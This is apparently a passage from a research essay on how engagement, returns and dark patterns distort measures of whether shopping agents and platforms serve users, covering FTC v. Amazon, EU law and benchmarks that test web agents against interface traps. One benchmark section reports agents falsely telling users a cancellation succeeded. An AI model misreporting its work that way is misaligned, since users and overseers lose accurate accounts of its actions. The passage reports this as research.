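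In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps a platform keep its users. Since then, companies have published several experiments with encouraging results. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When Meta's earlier rules predicted a match, they were right about 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction and watch time also rose in a seven-day test on a short-video platform.

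So measuring what users think doesn't have to cost a company engagement. I would not expect this to hold everywhere, though,

 because companies choose which experiments to publish, and a survey-based ranking that lost engagement would be less likely to appear. Meta also appears to have judged success partly with the same kind of survey that it used for training.

The choice of survey question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked Meta users how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests made no significant difference. In a 14-day test, ranking by predicted answers to the first question raised sessions per user by only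 about 0.03%, but it cut "not interested" feedback by 2.6%.

A person can expect to return to something they wish they used less. In the worked case above, the user keeps coming back when h is 0.9, even though nearly all of the benefit is gone. Repeat business is similarly weak evidence about a shopping agent, because it can stay high until the customer leaves for good.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly as a check. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower users' ratings, the platform should rely less on engagement. An auditor could run this check on an agent by plotting, for each past product test, the change in completion rate against the change in what buyers later said about their purchases.

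### Cancelled bookings and returned goods

Some customers of travel and retail companies cancel or return their purchases, which gives those companies a signal that feeds lack. *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb* (2022) gives an example of an earlier scoring scheme in which a booking earned 1.0, a click 0.2 and a cancellation −0.5. If those scores are added, a cancelled booking is still worth 0.5, more than two clicks. A cancelled booking counts as a partial success unless the penalty for cancelling is at least as large as the reward for booking.

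Airbnb later trained its ranking model to predict uncancelled bookings, which *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) describes as one of the company's main measures of success. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) still uses this measure to judge experiments.

The measure can work well alongside others. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) describes an experiment in which the company removed weaker listings from the search map for 34 million people and left the map unchanged for another 34 million. Uncancelled bookings rose by 1.9% and five-star trips by 2%, so the extra bookings were probably about as good as the usual ones. Agent A's extra purchases in the running example would fail this check.

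An uncancelled booking can still be a mistake. A guest who learns too late that the flat is above a nightclub, and can't get a refund, will probably go anyway. Airbnb has tried to catch some of these problems earlier with a model, described in *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025), that estimates at the time of booking whether the guest or host will need customer support. Giving this estimate more weight in the search ranking reduced bookings that needed support, but it also reduced total bookings. Airbnb chose a weight that cut bookings with support needs by 3.7% and host cancellations by 2.7% without lowering conversion.

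That helped guests without reducing sales. But a company that accepts only such improvements will leave other problems in place. Replacing agent A with agent B would prevent 20 regretted purchases per 100 requests, and each would count as a lost sale.

Alibaba has worked on the same problem for goods. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction*, predict the chance that someone who clicks on a product will buy it and not ask for a refund. They calculate this as

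chance of a kept purchase = chance of buying × (1 − chance of a refund after buying).

Suppose 10% of people who click on one jacket buy it, but 40% of those buyers get a refund. Another jacket sells to 8%, of whom 10% get a refund. The first has the higher conversion rate, but 7.2% of people who click on the second buy it and keep it, compared with 6% for the first.

Refunds take time to arrive, so a model trained only on purchases whose refund outcome is known learns from old data. Zhao and colleagues therefore train on partial information, such as whether a purchase happened within a day, and add the rest later. In a seven-day live test, their method raised the rate of unrefunded purchases by 5.21%. The system they compared it with already predicted unrefunded purchases, so this result doesn't show what a shop would gain by switching from a system that predicts all purchases. They also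 counted only refunds within three days of purchase, which would exclude the refund of a jacket that arrived on the fourth day.

*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines data from Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and calls the same quantity the *net conversion rate*. Products with higher conversion rates mostly had lower refund rates, as one would expect if both reflect how well a product suits its buyers. But the refund rate rose again in the highest group, with conversion rates above 80%. This rise is consistent with Goodhart's law but is weak evidence for it, because the dataset deliberately includes extra users with high refund rates, and comparing products doesn't show what would happen if a shop pushed any one product's conversion rate higher.

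Net conversion has a further limitation when an agent must decide whether to buy at all, because it counts a refunded purchase as zero, the same as no purchase. This does little harm in a ranked list, where a product that people return loses its place to a better one. But declining always scores 0, so an agent that scores 1 for a kept purchase and 0 otherwise never does worse by buying, however unlikely the user is to keep the item.

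In the running example, if users returned every purchase they regretted, agents A and B would both finish with 63 kept purchases per 100 requests. Net conversion would rate them equal, despite A's 20 extra returns. If users returned only half of the purchases they regretted, A would score 76.5 and B 66.5, and A would look better again.

A feature meant to reduce returns can also fail to do so. *SizeFlags* (2021) reports a test in which Zalando gave some customers personal advice on which size to order. Conversion and revenue per visit both rose by 2.1%, but size-related returns didn't fall significantly. Customers may have felt more confident without choosing better. The advice may also have brought in people who were otherwise too unsure to order, and whose orders were harder to get right. The paper's own method, tested in 14 countries, did reduce returns.

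A rise in returns also doesn't prove that buyers are worse off. *Product Returns and the Value of Search Prominence* (2024) presents an economic model in which people can order a product, try it and send it back. In the model, when recommendations improve, more people order the first thing they see and fewer keep searching. Total returns rise, but buyers spend less effort and more of them end up with something worth keeping. An auditor who finds more returns should therefore check how many more people kept something, and what each return cost the buyer.

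### How far the comparison with purchases goes

A feed can show people videos they may not like and learn from their reactions, because a bad video wastes only a few seconds before the user scrolls past it. An agent that learned what people want by buying things for them would be experimenting with their money. A user who regrets the purchase of a television loses hundreds of dollars, or at least an afternoon spent returning it.

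Retailers get better evidence of individual mistakes than feed operators do. About one in six purchases in Zhao and colleagues' data ended in a refund, which the shop could record without a survey. Buyers also have a reason to report a bad purchase, because they get their money back. Feed operators have to guess at dissatisfaction from rare complaints and weak predictions.

But people buy things far less often than they watch videos. Someone might see hundreds of clips in a week and buy a television once in eight years, so an agent can't learn from that person's last few mistakes. The developer has to pool data from many buyers, whose reasons for returning things will differ. Small changes in the regret rate will also take longer to detect, especially for expensive items that few people buy.

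The psychology in Kleinberg and colleagues' model applies only partly to purchasing agents, because the harm in the model comes from the user's own impulses. Someone who has delegated a purchase may never see the tempting alternatives, so an agent could protect them by ordering only the printer they asked for. Impulses still matter if the user is chatting with a shop's assistant and approving its suggestions on the spot, or if the agent has learned from past purchases that were impulsive.

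Sellers also have more control over returns than platforms have over what users say in a survey. A shop can raise its share of kept purchases by matching people with better products, but also by shortening the return period or making the cancel button hard to find.

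## What dark-pattern research shows about sales that rise as informed choice falls

A *dark pattern* is an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a flight. These designs can raise a conversion rate because some people buy without noticing, or without knowing what the purchase will cost. Researchers have measured the effect by changing only how a seller presents an offer, so the extra sales can't be due to the product.

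### When declining takes more effort

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans online. Partway through the survey, they told participants that they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan they had not requested, and that they would pay a monthly fee after six free months. They then randomly varied what participants had to do to get out of the plan.

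The control group saw plain options to accept or decline. In the mild condition, the accept button was labeled "recommended". To decline, people had to choose "other options" and then select a statement that they did not want to protect their data. In the aggressive condition, anyone who tried to decline also had to sit through pages about identity theft, each with a countdown, and then answer a confusingly worded confirmation question.

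| Group | Stayed enrolled | Increase over control | Share of enrolments due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | – | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points | 56% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points | 73% |

A company that chose between these designs by conversion rate would pick the aggressive one, even though nearly three-quarters of the people who subscribed under it would have turned the plan down if declining had been easy.

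Some participants were told the plan would cost $2.99 a month and others $8.99, with no detectable difference in how often they accepted. People who weigh up an offer are usually less keen on it at three times the price. An auditor can therefore vary the price or another important term and check whether the conversion rate changes. If it doesn't, many of the buyers may not be taking in the terms.

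In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. Obstruction means making people do unnecessary work to decline, which can wear down even someone who understands the offer. Asking buyers what they agreed to would catch hidden information and trick questions but could miss obstruction, so an auditor should also count the steps it takes to decline.

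Complaints are also a poor warning sign. The aggressive design annoyed people and led more of them to abandon the survey, but the mild design more than doubled enrolment without a comparable backlash. The mild design also had a larger effect on people with less education, so an average across all users may understate the problem for this group.

The setting probably exaggerates the effects somewhat, because people taking a paid survey want to finish it and may click through faster than they would with their own money at stake. But even the control group started out enrolled, so the 11.3% may include people who would never have signed up for the plan on their own.

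### Fees that appear at checkout

StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, used to include all fees in the prices it displayed. In 2015 it ran an experiment on several million users, some of whom saw the fees only at checkout. Fees were generally about 15% of the ticket price, before any delivery charge. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

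Users who saw the fees late were 14% more likely to complete a purchase and spent about 21% more. They also bought better tickets, and Blake and colleagues estimate that ticket quality accounts for at least 28% of the revenue difference between the two designs.

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 visitors buy when fees are shown upfront, spending an average of $200 per order. If fees were shown late, 114 would buy, spending about $212 per order, and revenue would rise from $20,000 to $24,200. The 14 extra orders would account for around $2,800 of the $4,200 increase, and higher spending per order would account for the rest. A completion rate would reflect only the extra orders.

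A fee shown only at checkout also makes an upgrade look cheaper. If one seat costs $100 and a better one $130, the upgrade appears to cost $30, but a 15% fee raises that to $34.50. A buyer can discover this by taking both tickets to checkout, which is tedious with two tickets and impractical with forty. Browsing data from the experiment support this explanation, since showing fees late made it harder for users to compare prices. According to an earlier version of the paper by Blake and colleagues, the effect lasted beyond people's first purchase and applied to experienced users, so knowing that fees exist evidently doesn't remove it.

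Everyone in the experiment could see the total before paying, but buyers had chosen a ticket using incomplete prices. By checkout, they had already spent time on it and perhaps started looking forward to the concert. Likewise, the approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet can't show whether the user or the agent compared full prices when choosing. An agent could avoid much of the problem by finding the total for every option it is seriously considering before ranking them.

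The experiment did not measure regret, and some of the extra buyers were presumably happy with seats they would otherwise have passed over, so it would be wrong to count all 14 extra orders as regretted. But the result does show that giving buyers less information when they compare options can produce a large rise in completions.

After the experiment, StubHub moved to showing fees late in the purchase. A ticket site that shows full prices looks more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so a company acting alone may lose customers to rivals with less honest designs. Part of any fall in completions will then come from people who bought the same thing elsewhere. A US rule that took effect in May 2025 requires sellers of live-event tickets to show the total price upfront, which removes this disadvantage for those who comply.

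### Subscriptions that outlast the wish for them

With a subscription, the seller can keep collecting money long after the customer would have stopped choosing to pay. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney measured this using records from a large payment card network. When a bank replaces a card, for instance because the old one has expired, the customer has to give the seller new details or the subscription ends. When a card expires has little to do with how much its owner likes a streaming service that month, so if far more people cancel in that month than in others, many of them were probably paying for something they no longer valued.

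*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) reports that cancellation rates for ten subscription services are much higher in months when subscribers' payment cards are replaced. *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, from the US economics research organisation NBER, describes a chart of retention among people whose cards were replaced a year after they subscribed. Retention drops at the replacement, then returns to its earlier trend, and is around 35% after 24 months.

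The researchers then estimated how much sellers would earn if people cancelled as soon as they wanted to. They modeled the delay in two ways, as the result of inattention and as the result of the cost or bother of switching. On average, these delays roughly double a seller's revenue from a given group of initial subscribers. An earlier version by Einav and colleagues put the increase from inattention alone at between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. It also found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

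A simplified calculation shows how often customers have to overlook a charge for revenue to double. Suppose a customer wants a service for ten months on average, and after that has a chance *a* each month of remembering to cancel before the next payment. They will then make (1 − *a*)/*a* unwanted payments on average. If *a* is one-half, that is one payment. If *a* is one in eleven, it is ten payments, which doubles the average revenue per customer.

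How much harm this does depends on why people stay. Strulov-Shlain, commenting on the paper in *Discussion*, writes that many long-standing subscribers would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended, which is bad, though it is unclear how bad. Some may have forgotten the subscription, while others may know about the charge but keep putting off the small chore of cancelling. The method can also overcount unwanted subscriptions, because entering a new card number is a chore too, and some people who lapse when their card is replaced may have wanted to stay.

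A consumer agent completes the task "start a free trial" on the day of the sign-up. A check for returns 30 days later won't detect a subscription that the user forgets in month four, and a renewal may look like evidence of satisfaction. An auditor should ask how many subscribers still use the service, and what share of them stay when they have to actively choose to renew.

### The case against Amazon

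The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over its Prime membership. Prime includes benefits such as free delivery and video streaming, and cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year when the case settled. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) notes that the US privacy group and other organisations had criticised the subscription designs at issue more than four years earlier.

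According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon offered shoppers Prime several times during checkout. A prominent button for free delivery also started a membership, while the option to buy without Prime was harder to find. The FTC alleged that in some cases the button to complete an order did not make clear that the customer was also agreeing to a recurring subscription.

According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon's online process for cancelling Prime had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to enrol. Amazon's internal name for the process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic. The pages reminded members of their benefits and offered alternatives to cancelling. Amazon changed the process in April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

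The FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed, avoided and even undid design changes that they knew would lead fewer people to enrol in Prime without consenting, because the changes would also have hurt the company's finances. If this is true, Amazon had evidence that clearer designs reduced sign-ups and treated the reduction as a reason to keep the less clear ones. Amazon couldn't have told from the size of the drop alone how many of the lost sign-ups were mistakes. It would also have needed to find out whether those people wanted Prime.

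The FTC also quoted internal remarks that it said showed staff knew about the problem. They include a comment that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and a description of unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer" (TV Technology, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case*). Short quotations chosen by one side in a lawsuit are weak evidence of what a whole company believed.

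Shortly before trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on online subscriptions, by collecting customers' billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that the court also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague. The two sides settled within days of the start of the jury trial, so the jury never decided the wider allegations that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and knowingly made it hard for them to cancel.

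Amazon did not admit wrongdoing and said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*). According to California Insider, Amazon also said that the settlement's requirements largely matched the sign-up and cancellation process it had used for several years.

The FTC (2025) announced the settlement on September 25, 2025. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), Amazon must give Prime a clear button for declining, disclose all important terms, obtain express informed consent and make cancelling easy, using a method similar to the one for signing up. The decline button can no longer read "No, I don't want free shipping", according to *Amazon to pay $2.5B in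 FTC settlement over ‘deceptive’ Prime tactics*.

Refunds went up to $51 per person, or between three and four months of the monthly fee. According to Consumers' Checkbook, they covered people who signed up through the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025, or who tried and failed to cancel. To get a refund automatically, a customer also had to have made very little use of Prime's benefits. Low use therefore served as a practical sign that someone may not have meant to join. An auditor could use the same sign for an agent's subscriptions, though it is imperfect because some people intend to use a service and then don't.

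The penalty was the largest the FTC had ever obtained for a violation of one of its rules. But the whole settlement equaled about 19 days of Amazon's subscription revenue, which was over $12 billion in the second quarter of 2025. A company that expects enforcement to be rare and slow could still decide that a confusing design is profitable.

### The law at the end of 2026

In the US, regulators still rely mainly on older laws. ROSCA requires online sellers to disclose a subscription's terms before taking billing details, to get informed consent and to provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

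In 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter rule, the click-to-cancel rule, which required that ending a subscription be no harder than starting one. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before it had fully taken effect, because the FTC had not completed a required economic analysis. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the decision brought back the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans where a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses, as book clubs used to do.

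The FTC restarted the rulemaking on March 11, 2026, but only by asking for comments. In its notice, which contains no draft text, the FTC asks whether a new rule is necessary at all (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). In May, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the 2024 rule as not in effect. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that the agency protects consumers best by winning cases in court (Steptoe, 2026).

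The EU may go further with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on November 11. It would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission says that more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps contain manipulative tactics, and that these tactics cost consumers €10.3 billion a year (Kitson, 2026, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). Figures like the 80% depend heavily on what researchers count as manipulative.

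Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices covered by existing consumer law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 10 would apply to any business with an online interface. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

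An annex would ban ten designs outright, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Existing law often prohibits such designs, but regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Auditors could use the list now to check a shop's assistant, since a chatbot can falsely claim that stock is low or keep nagging too.

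The proposal would also change free trials. Under Article 20, a customer would get a reminder and have to actively accept before a trial became a paid contract. Every free trial would then end with the kind of decision customers face when their payment card is replaced. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent*, suggests that companies would then need to track how many customers confirm the paid plan and how many stay beyond the first bill. Both are more informative than the number of trials started. Customers would also get reminders about later renewals, but they would have to actively accept only the switch from free to paid.

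Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, welcomes this rule but notes that a trial costing a symbolic €1 would escape it. He also says in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that the proposal's rules on AI shopping agents are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well in that area.

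None of this binds companies yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Under the current timetable, it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, the 2005 directive's bans on misleading and aggressive practices still apply.

### Examining the lost completions

Suppose a developer makes an agent state the full price and renewal terms before it asks for approval, and completed purchases fall by 12%. Judged by completion rate, the change failed, but whether it hurt users depends on which purchases they stopped making.

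Nobody can point to the individual users who would have bought under the old version, but a randomised test can give the total. Let C be the number of purchases in each group and K the number that users stand by once they know what they bought and on what terms. With groups of equal size, the share of lost purchases that users would have stood by is

s = (K_old − K_new) / (C_old − C_new).

The threshold from the buying rule applies here too. If a wanted purchase is again worth $10 to the user and a regretted one costs $30, the clearer version helps users overall when s is below 0.75. The table applies this threshold to two invented changes and to replacing agent A with agent B.

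| Change | Purchases: old → new | Stood by: old → new | Share of lost purchases that users would have stood by | Net effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price and terms shown early | 100 → 88 | 85 → 80 | 42% | +$160 |
| A long list of warnings before every order | 100 → 80 | 90 → 72 | 90% | −$120 |
| Agent A replaced with agent B | 90 → 70 | 63 → 63 | 0% | +$600 |

The long list of warnings makes users worse off. It prevents a fifth of the good purchases and a fifth of the bad ones, perhaps because users can't tell which warnings matter. More information doesn't always lead to more informed choices, so a fall in completions after a well-meant change doesn't prove that the old version was manipulative.

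To estimate K, the developer can contact a random sample of buyers from each group and ask what they think they agreed to. It can then remind them of the item, price and renewal terms, and ask whether they would make the purchase again. If buyers who used the old version are much more likely to get the price wrong, some of its extra sales probably came from confusion. Data on returns and actual use can supplement the answers, since people don't always like to admit a mistake.

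The test needs a lot of users. If about one in ten people buys, a comparison of 1,000 people in each group can't reliably distinguish 85 wanted purchases from 80. With 100,000 in each group, the difference between 8,500 and 8,000 would be about four times its standard error, or less if the developer surveys only a sample of the buyers. Small developers may have to combine results from several similar changes, or read individual cases instead.

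Lost sales are easier to interpret with agents than with websites, because the conversation usually begins with a request. An auditor can sample purchases made by the old version and check each one against that request. If the clearer version mostly sells fewer ink plans that nobody requested, there is little to worry about. If it sells fewer printers that users asked for, the developer should find out what put people off. Some users will have postponed the purchase or bought the same printer from another shop, so the auditor should wait a few weeks and ask them before counting those missing sales as a loss to the user.

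## Testing an agent for early commitment and unwanted extras

An agent that shops on ordinary websites encounters the same pre-ticked boxes and fees that appear late in checkout as a person does. Since late 2025, several research groups have built websites where they control these traps and can watch how an agent responds. They have mostly tested agents that act for the buyer, so the results are little help in judging a shop's own assistant, which may do the upselling itself.

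### How to run the test

For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), Ersoy, Lee and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four test websites: a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal. The researchers can switch each of 14 dark patterns on or off. In one task, the agent has to buy the best-reviewed water bottle, and the shop adds a warranty to the cart with it.

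An auditor should run the same request on the site with and without the trap, and repeat each run, since the same agent can act differently on the same page. The runs without the trap show whether the agent can do the task. Because the request, products and prices stay the same, any consistent change in the other runs comes from the trap.

Ersoy and colleagues log every click, scroll and keystroke, and a program checks the log against two lists of conditions. The agent completes the water bottle task if it adds the right bottle to the cart exactly once and clicks the checkout button. It falls for the trap if it checks out without removing the warranty. An agent can do both, and a completion rate would count that run as a success. Recording the two results separately gives four possible outcomes.

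| | Fell for the trap | Avoided the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | Deceived completion | Evaded completion |
| Did not finish | Deceived failure | Evaded failure |

The auditor should rely on the log because the agent's own report may be wrong. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated bookings and cancellations. In 440 runs, the site made cancelling difficult and the agent failed to cancel, but in 184 of those runs it told the user that it had succeeded. More than half of these false reports came from one very small model, but six other models also made them.

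Some of the simulated users should want the extra. When Liu's booking site ticked an optional extra in advance, agents bought it in 11.3% of the bookings where the user didn't want it, compared with none when the box started empty. But where the user did want it, agents left it out of 22% of bookings when the box was ticked in advance, compared with 40% when it started empty. The overall success rate didn't change, so an auditor who looked only at that rate would conclude that the tick had no effect.

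The auditor needs more requests to detect a smaller difference between agents. A test with 100 different requests would easily distinguish agent A from agent B in the running example. To have an 80% chance of telling 10 regretted purchases per 100 requests from 7, the auditor would need roughly 1,350 requests per agent. Repeating an old request adds less information than writing a new one, since an agent that misses a warranty once will often miss it again.

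### Finishing tasks and falling for traps

Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on 32 tasks. Each agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it read pages and click. In the main experiment, all six used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the differences between them come from the software. The researchers combined the tasks with dark patterns to make 88 scenarios, each containing one pattern, and ran every agent three times on each.

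On average, the agents fell for the trap in 41% of runs. Skyvern did so in 72.3% and BrowserUse in 69.3%, yet both were among the best at finishing tasks. On sites without traps, BrowserUse finished 76.3% of tasks and Skyvern 72.0%, compared with 30.8% for the weakest agents. The table shows each agent's outcomes with one trap present, as percentages of its runs. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of finished tasks in which the agent also fell for the trap.

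| Agent | Deceived completion | Deceived failure | Evaded completion | Evaded failure | Deceived share of finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 46.2 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 77% |
| Skyvern | 40.5 | 31.8 | 15.9 | 11.7 | 72% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 37.5 | 64% |
| Agent-E | 8.3 | 3.8 | 21.6 | 66.3 | 28% |
| WebArena | 5.0 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 67.2 | 22% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7 | 25.8 | 12.9 | 55.7 | 31% |

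A developer who ranked these agents by completion rate would choose BrowserUse, which finished about 60% of its tasks. But BrowserUse ranks second from last by evaded completions, while Agent-E ranks first despite finishing only 30% of its tasks. A deceived completion isn't always a regretted purchase, since some of the traps only get the agent to accept all cookies, which many users would forgive.

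The low rates of the weaker agents are also misleading. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 evaded failures and found that few of the agents had avoided the trap on purpose. Most had stalled at a pop-up, repeated the same steps, or given up before reaching the trap.

If an agent reaches the trap in a share r of runs and falls for it in a share d of those, counting deceived runs measures r × d. A weak agent that reaches the trap in 20% of runs and falls for it in 80% of those has a measured rate of 16%. A strong agent that reaches it in 95% of runs and falls for it in 60% of those has a measured rate of 57%. The strong agent therefore looks more than three times as easy to fool, even though it falls for the trap less often when it reaches it.

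Counting only finished tasks, as in the last column, removes part of this problem. The gap between strong and weak agents remains, but weak agents probably finish mainly the easy tasks, whose traps may be easier to avoid. To test for traps at checkout, an auditor could start every agent at checkout with the right product already in the cart.

Agents that finish tasks at similar rates can differ in how often they fall for traps. Ersoy and colleagues ran three of the agents with different models. Without traps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all finished between 65% and 69% of tasks. With a trap, they fell for it in 54%, 51% and 66% of runs respectively. A developer choosing between models with similar completion rates could therefore reduce the harm without lowering the completion rate much.

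Testing one trap at a time can also make an agent look safer than it is. BrowserUse ignored a political advert on the news site when it was the only trap, but clicked the advert's "donate now" button when three pop-ups also appeared.

### Agents compared with people

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared agents with people on 700 tasks, 600 on AI-generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each generated task has a control version without the trap. The agents completed at least 98.7% of these control tasks, so inability to do the tasks can't explain most of the cases where they avoided a trap. Depending on the agent, they fell for the traps in 59.6% to 78.5% of generated tasks, compared with 31.0% for people.

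Agents reached the result the user wanted in only 20% to 37% of these tasks. For most agents, this rate and the rate of falling for the trap add up to nearly 100%. That suggests that a run usually ended with either the right result or the one the trap led to, for example a different air fryer from the one the user should have got.

The gap between agents and people was smallest for what Cuvin and colleagues call sneaking, which includes hidden fees and items added to the cart. People fell for 54.5% of these traps and agents for 50.0% to 86.2%. The gap was much larger for social proof, such as claims about how many people are viewing an item. People fell for 17.7% of those traps and agents for 60.0% to 94.1%.

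A second comparison, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. It inserted traps into the live pages of 55 real websites and used 313 tasks that led to them. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the traps and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no statistically detectable difference overall. These rates exclude runs in which an agent never responded to the trap, so weak agents get less credit for avoiding traps by accident.

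People fell for about a third of the traps in both DECEPTICON and SusBench, but the results for agents differed. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the generated traps in DECEPTICON but only 31.7% in SusBench. The different software around the model is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because another agent that used BrowserUse, as GPT-5 did in SusBench, fell for 59.6% in DECEPTICON.

How the researchers made the traps probably matters more. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each generated task and used the result to make the trap harder. They did this only once per task, to avoid fitting the traps too closely to that agent, but the process still favours traps that work on agents. Guo and colleagues instead aimed for traps that people would take for normal web design, and 25 of the 29 participants believed the traps came from the websites themselves.

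This can't be the full explanation either, because agents also fell for 55.0% to 71.4% of the traps on the saved copies of real sites. The mix of traps also differed. Sneaking made up 45 of those 100 tasks, whereas SusBench includes several types that agents nearly always avoid, such as buttons that make one choice more prominent. Social proof in SusBench usually accompanies a side offer, like a free trial, which the agent can decline without affecting the main task. In DECEPTICON, a popularity claim can influence which product the agent rates best.

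The studies agree more closely about extras. In SusBench, people avoided 44.1% of preselected options, and agents only 13.3% to 36.7%. Both did even worse with hidden information, although the scoring was strict, since an agent failed if it never clicked the text that revealed an extra fee, whatever it did afterwards. The participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, and there were only 29 of them, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between people and agents.

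These rates for preselected options are far worse than the 11.3% Liu measured. One likely reason is that Liu's simulated users told the agent beforehand not to buy extras they hadn't requested. Liu's pages were also plain text, which may have made the extra easier to notice. An auditor should therefore test the agent with the instructions real users give it, and report the result for each type of trap.

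### Whether stronger models resist better

Cuvin and colleagues found some evidence that better models fall for more traps, which would mean that progress in AI makes the problem worse. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the share of tasks in which it fell for the trap rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also rose when it was allowed to reason for longer, from 37.6% with a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text) to 71.2% with a limit of 16,384. More reasoning made no clear difference to OpenAI's o3.

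One pair of runs shows how longer reasoning can backfire. In both, a pop-up prompted the agent to "secure" a particular air fryer before it sold out. With the short reasoning limit, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose a different air fryer. With the long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product and chose the promoted air fryer.

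But part of the rise may come from weak agents failing early. The smallest Qwen model reached the right result in 11.7% of tasks and fell for the trap in 38.5%, so at least 49.8% of its runs ended in neither. For the largest model, the two rates add up to more than 100%. Gemini shows a similar but weaker pattern, with at least 46% of runs ending in neither result under the short limit and possibly as few as 2% under the long one. Comparing the model sizes and limits on the control tasks too would help to separate how likely agents are to fall for the trap from their ability to reach it.

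The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The closest thing to a retest on 2026 models is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which uses nine simulated marketplaces. In each task, exactly one product best meets the user's request. The researchers ran every task with and without eight kinds of steering, including sponsored listings, fees that appear late and preselected add-ons. All the facts on the pages were true, and the agent could find them before buying.

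Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% with it. The strongest of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Li and colleagues describe this as a stress test because all eight kinds of steering were on at once. When they tested each kind separately on the general shop, sponsored placement lowered Sol's score the most, from 100% to 63.3%. Fees that appeared late lowered it to 83.3%, and preselected add-ons lowered it by at most 10 points.

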